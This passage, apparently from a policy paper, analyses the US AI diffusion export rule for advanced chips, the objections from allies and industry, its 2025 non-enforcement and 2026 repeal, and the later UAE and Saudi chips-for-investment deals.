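BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a set of questions and answers, confirms that an approved company's chips did not count toward the national cap. Three companies with national status could therefore together hold 960,000 H100s in a country with a cap of 49,900. So the cap mostly restricted buyers who had not accepted American supervision and gave them a strong reason to accept it.

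An approved company's data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud systems that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS banned windows in the core server areas and required either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services could enter only with an escort. Companies also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese suppliers.

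Approved companies had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, and those with national status also had to submit a customer list. Applicants for national status had to show that they could verify their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested doing this by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar location checks built into the chips themselves.

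National status also depended on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States. If either government withdrew, BIS could revoke the status. A company that had spent billions on a data center and followed every rule could therefore still lose its authorization because of a diplomatic dispute.

### Controls on trained models

BIS also required a license for the first time to export the weights of the most powerful closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). BIS's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), gives the initial threshold as 10²⁶ computational operations in training. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no model had reached that level. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on chips made with American technology.

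Companies from the top group could still move such weights to secure data centers outside the arms-embargoed countries. Companies from anywhere else faced a presumption of denial. Approved companies also needed permission to train a model above the threshold in a country outside the top group, or to rent chips to a customer from such a country to train one. They could run finished models in middle-group countries and make limited adjustments to them.

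The caps alone would not have prevented frontier training in the middle group of countries. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a buyer with a country's entire allocation of 49,900 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. With the 1,699 chips allowed under the small-order exception, the same training would take almost five years. The small-order limit was therefore a barrier to training a frontier model unless buyers pooled their chips, while the national cap was a barrier only if the chips were divided among many buyers.

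BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model that was less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. CSIS argued that this would encourage middle-group countries to develop open models, a field in which China was already the most prolific contributor. CSIS also thought the exemption for open models would be hard to apply, because a cloud company cannot know before training starts whether its customer will publish the result.

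### How much had to stay at home

Universal status came with limits on where a company could put its chips. The regulation confirms the widely reported shares:

- A company could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 close allies.
- It could place no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.
- If it was based in the United States, it could place no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

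A French or Japanese company with universal status had to stay within the first two limits, but only American companies had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. BIS calculated the shares from the total TPP of the advanced chips that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. The limits therefore would not have applied to an AI developer that rented all its compute, though they would have applied to its cloud provider.

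For example, an American company that owns a million H100s must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It may place up to 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country there, so it needs at least four countries to use the full allowance. It might put 70,000 each in Malaysia, India and the Emirates and 40,000 in Brazil. Up to 250,000 more could then go to close allies such as Australia. If the company put none in the middle group, it could place up to 500,000 in allied countries.

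The 70,000 chips in Malaysia would exceed the country's entire national cap, but the cap did not apply to them. The company could get the same processing power as 70,000 H100s from about 31,000 B200s.

If the company instead wants 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, it needs about 1.43 million chips in total (100,000 ÷ 0.07) to stay within 7 percent, and at least 714,000 of them must be in the United States. Adding 30,000 chips in Malaysia therefore requires adding roughly 400,000 elsewhere, including at least 214,000 in the United States if the company started with the minimum there.

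Under those limits, a company's foreign growth depended on its domestic growth. A company that had reached the limits and could not get enough electricity in Virginia or Texas would also have to stop expanding in Malaysia.

Universal status was optional. A company that disliked the shares could apply for ordinary licenses, but its chips would then count against the host country's cap. That might have been good enough for a small cloud company, but the cap would have been far too small for a hyperscaler planning several large sites in the middle group.

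### Federal land for data centers

The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the diffusion rule made sense only if combined with reforms to American permitting and energy policy. The Biden administration tried to make some of these reforms with its January 14 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). One stated reason for the order was the danger that the United States would come to depend on other countries' infrastructure to develop and run powerful AI.

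Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each by the end of February 2025 and to choose companies to lease them by the end of June. The goal was for agencies to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025, and for builders to break ground by January 1, 2026, and have the data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027. Each site was for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could produce a model roughly matching the best of its time.

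This was fast, and Biden attached a lot of conditions. Companies had to pay for everything, including environmental reviews and rent at market value. They had to secure enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour. Gas plants qualified only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide, which would have ruled out most of the gas power Aschenbrenner had in mind. The order also required builders to plan how they would offer spare compute to startups and to explore uses for their waste heat.

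Other conditions served the same purpose as export denial. Builders had to meet federal standards for protecting model weights, report where their money came from, and keep out investors whom the two departments considered a security risk. They had to work with the government's AI Safety Institute to test models for national security risks. They also had to buy an appropriate share of their advanced chips from American factories, as far as practicable, or draw up a plan to start using American-made chips. The order mentioned only fabrication, so a processor fabricated in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan could apparently count.

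According to the legal database CounselStack, Trump revoked Biden's broad 2023 order on AI safety on his first day in office but left the infrastructure order in place until July 23, 2025. Biden had wanted companies to pay the full cost of their projects, but Trump's replacement order directed the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

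### Stargate as a signal

Trump presented Stargate himself on his first full day in office and promised to use emergency powers to help get it built. The announcement changed no law and committed no federal money, but it mattered as policy because companies could conclude from it that support for the domestic buildout would survive the change of government, whatever happened to Biden's export rule.

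Stargate also showed how hard it was to separate the domestic buildout from the countries whose chip imports BIS had just capped. One of its four initial investors was MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi. Another, Oracle, had been among the loudest opponents of the diffusion rule.

Stargate's planned spending, an average of $125 billion a year, looked extraordinary at the time but no longer does. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition*, a later Carnegie paper, that the biggest American technology companies would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, more than five times that average.

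### The case for the rule

Biden's officials openly wanted to influence where companies built. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the BIS announcement that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". Rhodium Group likewise read the 50 percent requirement as a way to keep the United States at the center of frontier training.

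Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave a broader account the day after the announcement in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim 2025), which describes compute as a point of strategic leverage. The US government wanted American leadership, better security and the spread of useful AI, and these aims often conflict. By controlling the chips, it could attach security conditions to AI's spread instead of blocking it. Cloud companies from the top group would play the leading role.

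According to CSIS, officials did not leave this to the market because cloud companies build where power is cheap, construction is easy and governments offer incentives, and some of those places have close ties to Beijing. BIS cannot inspect every data center, and demand was growing too fast for all the new clusters to be built in the United States. BIS therefore tried to reduce the number of chips that circulated freely and to route the rest through companies it could audit. If this worked, customers in the middle group would rent from American clouds, build their software around them and find it expensive to leave.

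The diffusion rule assumed that buyers had no good alternative to American chips. Officials told critics that China could not export many AI chips while its own companies were short of them, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data center outside China with its own advanced chips. CSIS agreed about the near term but doubted that the advantage would last, and it warned that countries deliberately kept a generation behind would look for ways around American suppliers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) endorsed the rule's core security aims in an April statement but recommended changes to make it easier to carry out.

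The assumption was reasonable for 2025, but much of the rule's benefit would have come later. A company deciding in 2025 where to put a data center for the 2030s had to guess whether the caps, the alliances and China's chip shortage would all last that long.

### Would companies have built elsewhere?

The industry as a whole already met the limits. CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the United States had more than half of the world's AI data center capacity, and more than three quarters when combined with the 18 allies. SemiAnalysis expected more than ten gigawatt-scale campuses to open in the United States within two years. The 50 percent requirement would mostly have required what the hyperscalers, as a group, were already doing.

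Industry averages don't show which companies would have had to change their plans. Oracle is the clearest example. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this would probably exceed the 7 percent limit. If investment is roughly proportional to processing power, Oracle would have needed about $93 billion of AI computing worldwide to keep that investment within the limit for a single middle-group country. Stargate could have helped, since any chips Oracle bought for American sites would have raised the number it could own in Malaysia.

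Malaysia had the most to lose of any country. SemiAnalysis expected its data center capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, much of it designed for the newest Nvidia chips. Local developers had borrowed heavily and could not afford to keep buildings empty while waiting for national status. CSIS expected them to lease to cloud companies from the top group, which could move in at once. The rule would then have changed a data center's tenant but not its location, at least until the tenant reached the 7 percent limit.

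Chips kept out of Malaysia would not necessarily have gone to the United States. CSIS named Australia as the ally most likely to benefit, with about 3 gigawatts planned, plenty of energy and experienced data center firms. The 7 and 25 percent limits pushed companies out of the middle group of countries, but they could still build in any close ally. Only the 50 percent limit pushed them to build in the United States, and most met it with room to spare.

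Delay would have influenced these choices too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value, and that speed matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. Universal status was valuable because it replaced months of licensing with a single approval. But a company that had reached its limit abroad and faced a long wait for power at home would have found the siting shares very expensive. Some would surely have built less, which would not have improved the compute ratio.

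The limits would have most affected projects that barely existed yet. According to SemiAnalysis, Google was considering 3 gigawatts of data centers in Saudi Arabia. Assuming equal computing power per watt, Google would have needed about 43 gigawatts worldwide to keep the Saudi share within 7 percent, and at least half of that total would have had to be in the United States. The total is equivalent to more than eight of the 5-gigawatt zones that IFP proposed. G42 was planning 5 gigawatts across the Middle East, but it could not get universal status, so the national ceilings would have applied instead.

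The Carnegie Endowment expected the rule to encourage more data centers in the United States. That seems right for the 2030s, when Gulf campuses might otherwise have drawn a large share of American companies' chips. Before 2028, the rule would probably have moved some projects from Southeast Asia to Australia but added few in the United States that were not already planned there. These effects were never tested. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but BIS told its officers not to enforce the requirements due to start that day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

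## Why the diffusion rule was dropped in 2025 and repealed in 2026

Protests began on the day BIS announced the diffusion rule, which put ten EU members in the top group and the other 17 in the middle one. The European Commission's technology and trade commissioners objected in their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and looked forward to dealing with the next administration, which would take office a week later.

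The European Parliament debated the matter in February 2025. According to its briefing for the debate, *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members thought that sorting EU countries into tiers endangered the single market. Companies in the favored countries had cause to worry too, because the limits on computing power in middle-group countries would have applied to a French cloud company in Poland as well as in Malaysia. *America's AI Strategy*, an article from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that this would have held the company back in most of the EU.

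Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the rule "a bad signal for Poland" and said Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the restrictions could set back Poland's digital strategy and discourage the big cloud companies from building there. Noach Hacker, the economic affairs minister at Israel's embassy in Washington, said that leaving Israel out "misrepresents the strategic and economic reality." CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel the slight "bitterly", and attributed Switzerland's placement to neutrality and India's to a history of nonalignment.

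Every middle-group country had the same cap, whatever its size. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, with about six million people between them, could have imported about 150,000 H100s by the end of 2027, as many as xAI's Colossus held in June 2025. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could have imported a third as many. The cap gave India a practical grievance, but the Baltic states had more reason to complain about their status than about their supply of chips.

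The rule even helped some countries. CSIS noted that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a license for every advanced chip, could have placed small orders without one under the new rule. Poland had needed no licenses before, so BIS was tightening the rules for a NATO member while loosening them slightly for Gulf monarchies, which is hard to justify to Poland.

### Nvidia, Oracle and the fear of Huawei

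Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", and the Semiconductor Industry Association also protested, as Clarke reported in *Europe joins protests against Bidens' AI chip sales restrictions*. Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, published three blog posts against it in two months. In *America Last*, Glueck (2025) insisted that technology companies and "China hawks" agreed completely on the need to beat China in AI, but he objected to the rule's method. Oracle had an obvious interest in a different method because of its plans for Malaysia.

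The critics' main strategic argument was that capped buyers would turn to China. In the Wilson Center's version, a country that reaches its cap, or whose American cloud supplier reaches its 7 percent limit, still wants a data center on its own soil. Chinese firms offer to build one, with enough subsidized equipment and services to make up for weaker chips. They then spend the revenue, which American firms would otherwise have earned, on research. Chinese cloud companies may also gain access to the country's data. The Wilson Center compared this to telecommunications, where Washington kept Huawei out of allied networks but had no American supplier to offer other countries.

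The comparison is weak for 2025. Huawei won telecommunications contracts because it had good equipment ready to sell, but American companies had the better AI chips. CSIS judged Huawei at least one or two generations behind and unable to replace Nvidia in the short term. A Malaysian company that couldn't get more H100s in 2026 would mostly have gone without or rented from an American cloud company.

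CSIS had a more plausible worry, that several middle-group countries might work together on a "Third Way" and build AI systems a step below the best that didn't require American permission. They could do this without preferring China if they considered the United States too risky a supplier to rely on. It would take years, and nobody in Washington could easily see or punish the early decisions.

On the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, BIS also acted against Huawei directly by issuing guidance on its Ascend chips. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the guidance rested on General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods exported or made in breach of US controls. BIS suspected that the Ascend chips were such goods, because making them takes American technology and Huawei had no license for it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds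 Biden-era AI export controls* reported that, under the guidance, using the chips anywhere in the world would break American law. BIS's announcement now uses the milder phrase "the risks of using" them. Under either wording, countries just freed from an American cap could still get into trouble with BIS for buying from Huawei, the main alternative.

### Anthropic's case for a stricter rule

Anthropic wanted to keep the diffusion rule and tighten it. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed about two weeks before companies had to comply, Anthropic linked the two halves of the strategy more directly than most defenders did. It said the rule should limit China's access to compute and ensure that the coming buildout "takes place in America and by American firms."

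It feared that AI data centers would follow chip factories abroad. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Americans had also developed solar panels and lithium-ion batteries first, but Chinese firms now dominated both industries. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a summary of the comment, credited the rule's domestic share requirement and foreign caps with preventing a repeat. Under them, a country that wanted a lot of compute would have to invest in American data centers and accept American export controls.

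An American company that builds a data center in Malaysia still owns it, fills it with American-designed chips and answers to BIS for what happens there, so the data center has little in common with a Chinese solar factory. A better reason to build at home is Aschenbrenner's fear that a foreign ruler could seize the site or help spies get into it.

Anthropic also argued that denying rivals advanced chips works better the longer it lasts. It cited figures from the research group Epoch AI, which found that the compute used to train leading American models had grown fivefold a year since late 2021, while that of Chinese models had grown only threefold. At those rates the American advantage grows by two-thirds every year and more than quadruples in three. But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before BIS's first broad chip controls in October 2022, so the controls cannot be the whole explanation.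 The figures are also little evidence for or against the diffusion rule itself, because BIS already refused China the best chips and would continue to do so with or without caps on countries such as Poland.

The diffusion rule would have added a way to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, and Anthropic had better evidence on this point. It cited smuggling cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including processors hidden in fake pregnancy bellies and GPUs packed with live lobsters. It said Chinese firms were setting up shell companies in third countries and stockpiling chips before the May 15 deadline. Anthropic therefore wanted BIS to lower the small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s and Congress to give BIS more money for enforcement.

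Anthropic also responded on Huawei, arguing that buyers who switched to its chips would face higher electricity bills and long waits. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and an estimated 80 percent of the company's older 910B chips came out of the factory defective.

By spring 2025, even the rule's defenders mostly agreed that friendly countries needed a better offer. Anthropic proposed letting middle-group countries with secure data centers obtain more chips through agreements between governments. A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) article advised the new administration to keep the tiers but revise them. The alternatives it described were to repeal the rule without a replacement and sell as many chips as possible, or to bargain with countries one at a time, using chips as leverage. CNAS wanted Washington to balance any restrictions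 with more effort to sell American AI to allies.

### Eighteen months from announcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the diffusion rule, in a press release from BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). People often describe this announcement as the repeal itself, but BIS had yet to publish the regulation that would formally repeal the rule. It promised to do so, and to issue a replacement later. In the meantime, Jeffery Kessler, who led BIS, told his officers not to enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status."

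Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, had testified to a Senate committee a few days earlier, after news of the decision came out. Altman liked the idea of "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", though he still wanted some guardrails. Su was happy to see the rule go and asked for simple rules that allies could follow.

The simple rules didn't come in 2025, and BIS published no repeal that year, so the diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS sent the White House a final rule on the subject in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

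Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. Agencies have to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, found that the repeal was not yet a rule, because it was only a plan and BIS had taken none of the legal steps. But the order not to enforce the diffusion rule applied to every exporter and was final, so it was a rule that BIS should have submitted. GAO also found that BIS had published two versions of the press release, one saying it had "announced" a rescission and the other saying it had "initiated" one.

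GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) noted in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Still, exporters now faced a regulation that was in force on paper but ignored by the government, and GAO's official opinion was that the government had not followed the law in ignoring it.

#### The rule about Chinese companies abroad

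The confusion mattered most for Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send them advanced chips. In the diffusion rule, BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the section that contained the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS then announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, it was unclear whether it would still enforce the older requirement.

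BIS answered on Sunday, May 31, 2026, that exporters still needed the license because the requirement was older than the diffusion rule. Genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the regulations could keep using their existing chips until further notice, but BIS did not define who counted as genuine.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have used an 18-month gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, but only about twelve and a half months had passed since BIS announced it would stop enforcing the rule. According to Bloomberg, Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. BIS's legal reading is reasonable, since repealing an addition would not normally repeal what came before it. But exporters were unsure enough to ask, and BIS took a year to answer. A seller who wanted to believe that sales to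 a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia were legal could cite that uncertainty.

#### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule, effective November 19, 2026. It removed the worldwide license requirement, the country caps and approvals built around that requirement, and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster found that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive controlled items to develop, make or store chips. Chip designers and packaging firms depend on this exception because an unfinished processor may cross several borders before anyone can use it.

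In the same document, BIS wrote new controls on rented chips and on five countries, including Malaysia. The table shows the result for four buyers, each seeking a large order of H100s.

| Buyer | Before the diffusion rule | Under the diffusion rule as written | In practice, May 2025 to November 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish company, in Poland | No license | License | No license | No license |
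| Saudi company, in Saudi Arabia | License | License | License | License |
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | No license | License | No license | License |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, in Malaysia | License | License | License, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 | License |

### The July 2025 plan

On July 23, 2025, ten weeks after abandoning the diffusion rule, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan again combined building at home with keeping chips from rivals, but it put much more weight on selling to friendly countries. Trump signed one order on building and another on selling the same day.

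Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covered AI data centers that would need more than 100 megawatts of new power. He told agencies to shorten environmental reviews and make federal land available. Biden had offered federal land too, but only to companies that bought enough new clean power. Trump extended the faster treatment to gas turbines and equipment for coal and nuclear plants. Neither the plan nor the order required companies to keep any share of their computing power in the United States.

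In *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers. Each package would contain chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications, and the companies had to say which countries they wanted to sell it to. The government would help finance the packages it chose. Sellers still had to obey export controls, but countries such as Poland, whose chip purchases Biden's officials had capped, were now being offered help paying for them.

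The plan proposed checking the location of advanced chips to keep them out of hostile countries, and extending export controls to more of the parts inside chipmaking tools. It also called for pressure, including tariffs if necessary, on allies whose companies sold China what American companies could not. Friendly countries would therefore be customers for American chips, but those that made chipmaking equipment would still have to give up sales to China.

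Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the support for infrastructure and said strict export controls were still a crucial next step. Government-backed exports can also hinder building at home, because they compete with American data centers for chips, memory and turbines whenever these are scarce. The diffusion rule had dealt with that by reserving half of each approved American company's computing power for the United States, while the July plan assumed there would be enough for everyone.

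### What was lost with the siting shares

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that, without the rule, the administration would need another way to ensure that companies built the most advanced data centers in the United States. The administration chose to make building them there easier. The Wilson Center had recommended this, arguing that plentiful power and skilled people would do more than quotas to keep data centers in the country.

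That works as long as the United States is the best place to build. A company short of electricity at home may now expand in Brazil or Malaysia without adding anything in the United States. Dropping the rule had little effect in 2025, when the industry as a whole already met the limits. The effect could become large in the 2030s if the United States remains short of electricity.

Washington kept some control over chip sales in the Gulf because the license requirement for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates dated from 2023, before the diffusion rule. Officials could still attach conditions to each large sale there, including investment in American data centers. They could not impose such conditions on an American company building in Malaysia. Even under the November 2026 rule, American-headquartered companies there need no license if they file the required reports.

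The security conditions for approved companies were probably a greater loss than the location limits. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, it gave up yearly outside inspections and regular reports on chips in more than a hundred countries. BIS could have dropped the caps and kept the rest of the rule. The Wilson Center, which opposed the caps, had wanted to keep the licensing and security requirements and collect more reports.

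### Ranked allies or conflicting aims

The statements quoted above objected to Washington calling some countries less trustworthy than others, and BIS itself gave the same reason when it dropped the rule. None of the statements objected to keeping chips from China or to building clusters in America. Virkkunen, Šefčovič, Gawkowski and Hacker would have had little to complain about if BIS had put every EU and NATO member in the top group, along with Israel, Switzerland and India.

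Oracle would still have opposed the rule because of Malaysia, and Nvidia would still have faced caps on sales to much of the world. Their complaint was about a real conflict between building at home and selling to friendly countries, not about refusing chips to China. The Wilson Center came closest to saying that denial would damage American AI when it warned that lost sales would leave less money for research. That matters less when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips it doesn't send to Warsaw to a buyer in Texas.

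Timing also hurt the rule. Biden's officials issued it in their last week and left their successors to enforce it. Kessler condemned it both because it was Biden's and because he thought it was bad policy. An administration that had written the rule itself might have moved Poland to a less restricted group and kept the rule.

The November 2026 rule is the best evidence of which parts of the diffusion rule the Trump administration still needed. After an eighteen-month gap, the administration again required licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought smugglers were using those countries to supply China. It did not reimpose licenses on Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland, the allies whose placement had caused the most offense, or bring back the siting shares. Export denial still required controls on third countries, but BIS now chose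 those countries for their smuggling risk.

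## Chips in return for investment in American data centers: the Gulf deals and the 2026 draft rule

On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for the largest AI campus outside the United States. Under the new arrangement, a foreign buyer would help pay for American clusters in return for chips, whereas the diffusion rule had set limits on building abroad. The administration made a similar deal with Saudi Arabia, and in early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that could have extended this approach to close allies.

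### The Abu Dhabi campus

The planned UAE campus would hold 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles. G42 would build the data centers and American companies would operate them, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the site, and Commerce presented the campus as a base for serving them. G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

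Bloomberg reported that Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 (*Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE*, carried by NDTV, 2025). TechInformed reported that the arrangement would run at least through 2027 and perhaps to 2030. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts (cited in *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres*, Gulf Today, 2025). A year's supply of 500,000 chips would therefore need about 970 megawatts, and the 5-gigawatt campus would take roughly five years to fill. That fits Heim's estimate that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million B200s (quoted in *Sheikh Mohamed, Trump launch largest AI campus outside US*, Economy Middle East).

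These numbers are far larger than anything Biden's officials had offered. By CSIS's conversion, the diffusion rule capped the whole country at the equivalent of 13,200 GB300s over three years. As an approved company, G42 could have held the equivalent of about 85,000 in 2027. A fifth of 500,000 chips a year would give G42 100,000 annually.

At one point Trump's officials had planned to approve only about 100,000 chips a year in total. NDTV reported that some officials thought the United States had received too little for the increase, particularly on China, and that the security conditions lacked detail. The two governments publicly promised to check customers' identities and to reserve the computing power for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not disclosed, and perhaps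 not yet decided, other crucial terms.

### What the Emirates promised in return

The central promise, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit, was that the Emirates would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE." Bloomberg later described a different measure, under which the Emirates would invest a dollar for every dollar's worth of chips it received.

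The two versions could produce quite different amounts of building. Under the White House version, the Emirates would match a gigawatt opened in Abu Dhabi with another in the United States. Under Bloomberg's version, it would have to invest only as much as the chips cost. Aschenbrenner estimates that GPUs make up 50 to 60 percent of a data center's cost, so the money would pay for little more than half of an equivalent American site.

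Either version calls for less American capacity than the diffusion rule did. That rule's siting shares required a hyperscaler to have at least 7 gigawatts in the United States for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. But most of the industry was going to build that much anyway, and the rule brought in no foreign money.

The Emirati promise may add nothing, depending on what counts as investment. Buying a stake in an already financed project would satisfy the words "invest in" without adding any chips. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, had already joined Stargate in January 2025, four months before the agreement.

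The promise was part of a larger pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in fields from energy to manufacturing. One of the smaller deals could help the United States withstand Chinese retaliation. The American defense company RTX agreed to work with two Emirati partners to produce gallium, which China no longer sold to the United States.

### The Saudi version

Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion in November 2025, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership*. Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years and to expand into American data centers, according to SpaceDaily. HUMAIN (2025) named a New York company, Global AI, as its partner for building in the United States.

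American companies wanted computing power in Saudi Arabia too. Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center there with Humain. So some of the Gulf's money was to go to American data centers, and some of the chips sent to the Gulf were to be used by American companies.

### What had arrived by late 2026

The first licenses came in October 2025, after the Emirates had made concrete plans for matching investment. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American companies operating in the Emirates, but none for G42. A US official declined to give the exact value of the chips or of the investment. Some Emirati officials were already frustrated with the pace.

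On November 19, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treated the approvals as a regulatory precedent and part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy". They were a modest start for G42, since 35,000 GB300s, measured in TPP, come to about half of what the diffusion rule would have let it hold at the end of 2026 if BIS had approved the company.

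The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the Emirates by May 2026, a year after the announcement, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy expected 500 megawatts of the campus to open that year, though the companies had promised 200. In December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that G42 had completed the first two buildings, which together have 200 megawatts of capacity, 4 percent of the planned total. The buildings may still lack some of their chips.

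Saudi Arabia had made less progress with Nvidia. Humain had chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, in service by August 2026, according to *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (TradeArabia, 2026). In October, Humain announced a plan for about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs and up to 84 megawatts (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026). The GPU count is less than 5 percent of the 600,000 Humain had talked about a year earlier. An unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

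The investment is harder to trace than the chips. In July 2026 BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, but the White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. A rise of that size in three years is implausible, so the larger figure probably includes pledges. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that Gulf funds were discussing a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, but the company could spend that money on salaries or on renting computing power abroad instead of on building American data centers.

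#### Chips without licenses

In July 2026, BIS ended most of the arrangements that had tied Emirati chip purchases to investment. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), let Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud business, Core42, receive advanced chips without a license. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, got the same treatment for their Emirati operations. Everyone else in the UAE still needed a license, though companies could apply for the same treatment, and BIS promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX.

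BIS did not require matching investment for any of this. It wrote that the change would not compromise the American buildout, but it set no limit on chips to ensure this. It did set an ownership condition for G42 and Core42. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then.

Officials had been enforcing the bargain through licenses. In October 2025 they timed approvals according to how firm the Emirates' investment plans were. After July 2026 they could still complain or take G42 off the list if the investment didn't appear, but they could no longer hold back individual shipments.

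### The draft rule for everyone else

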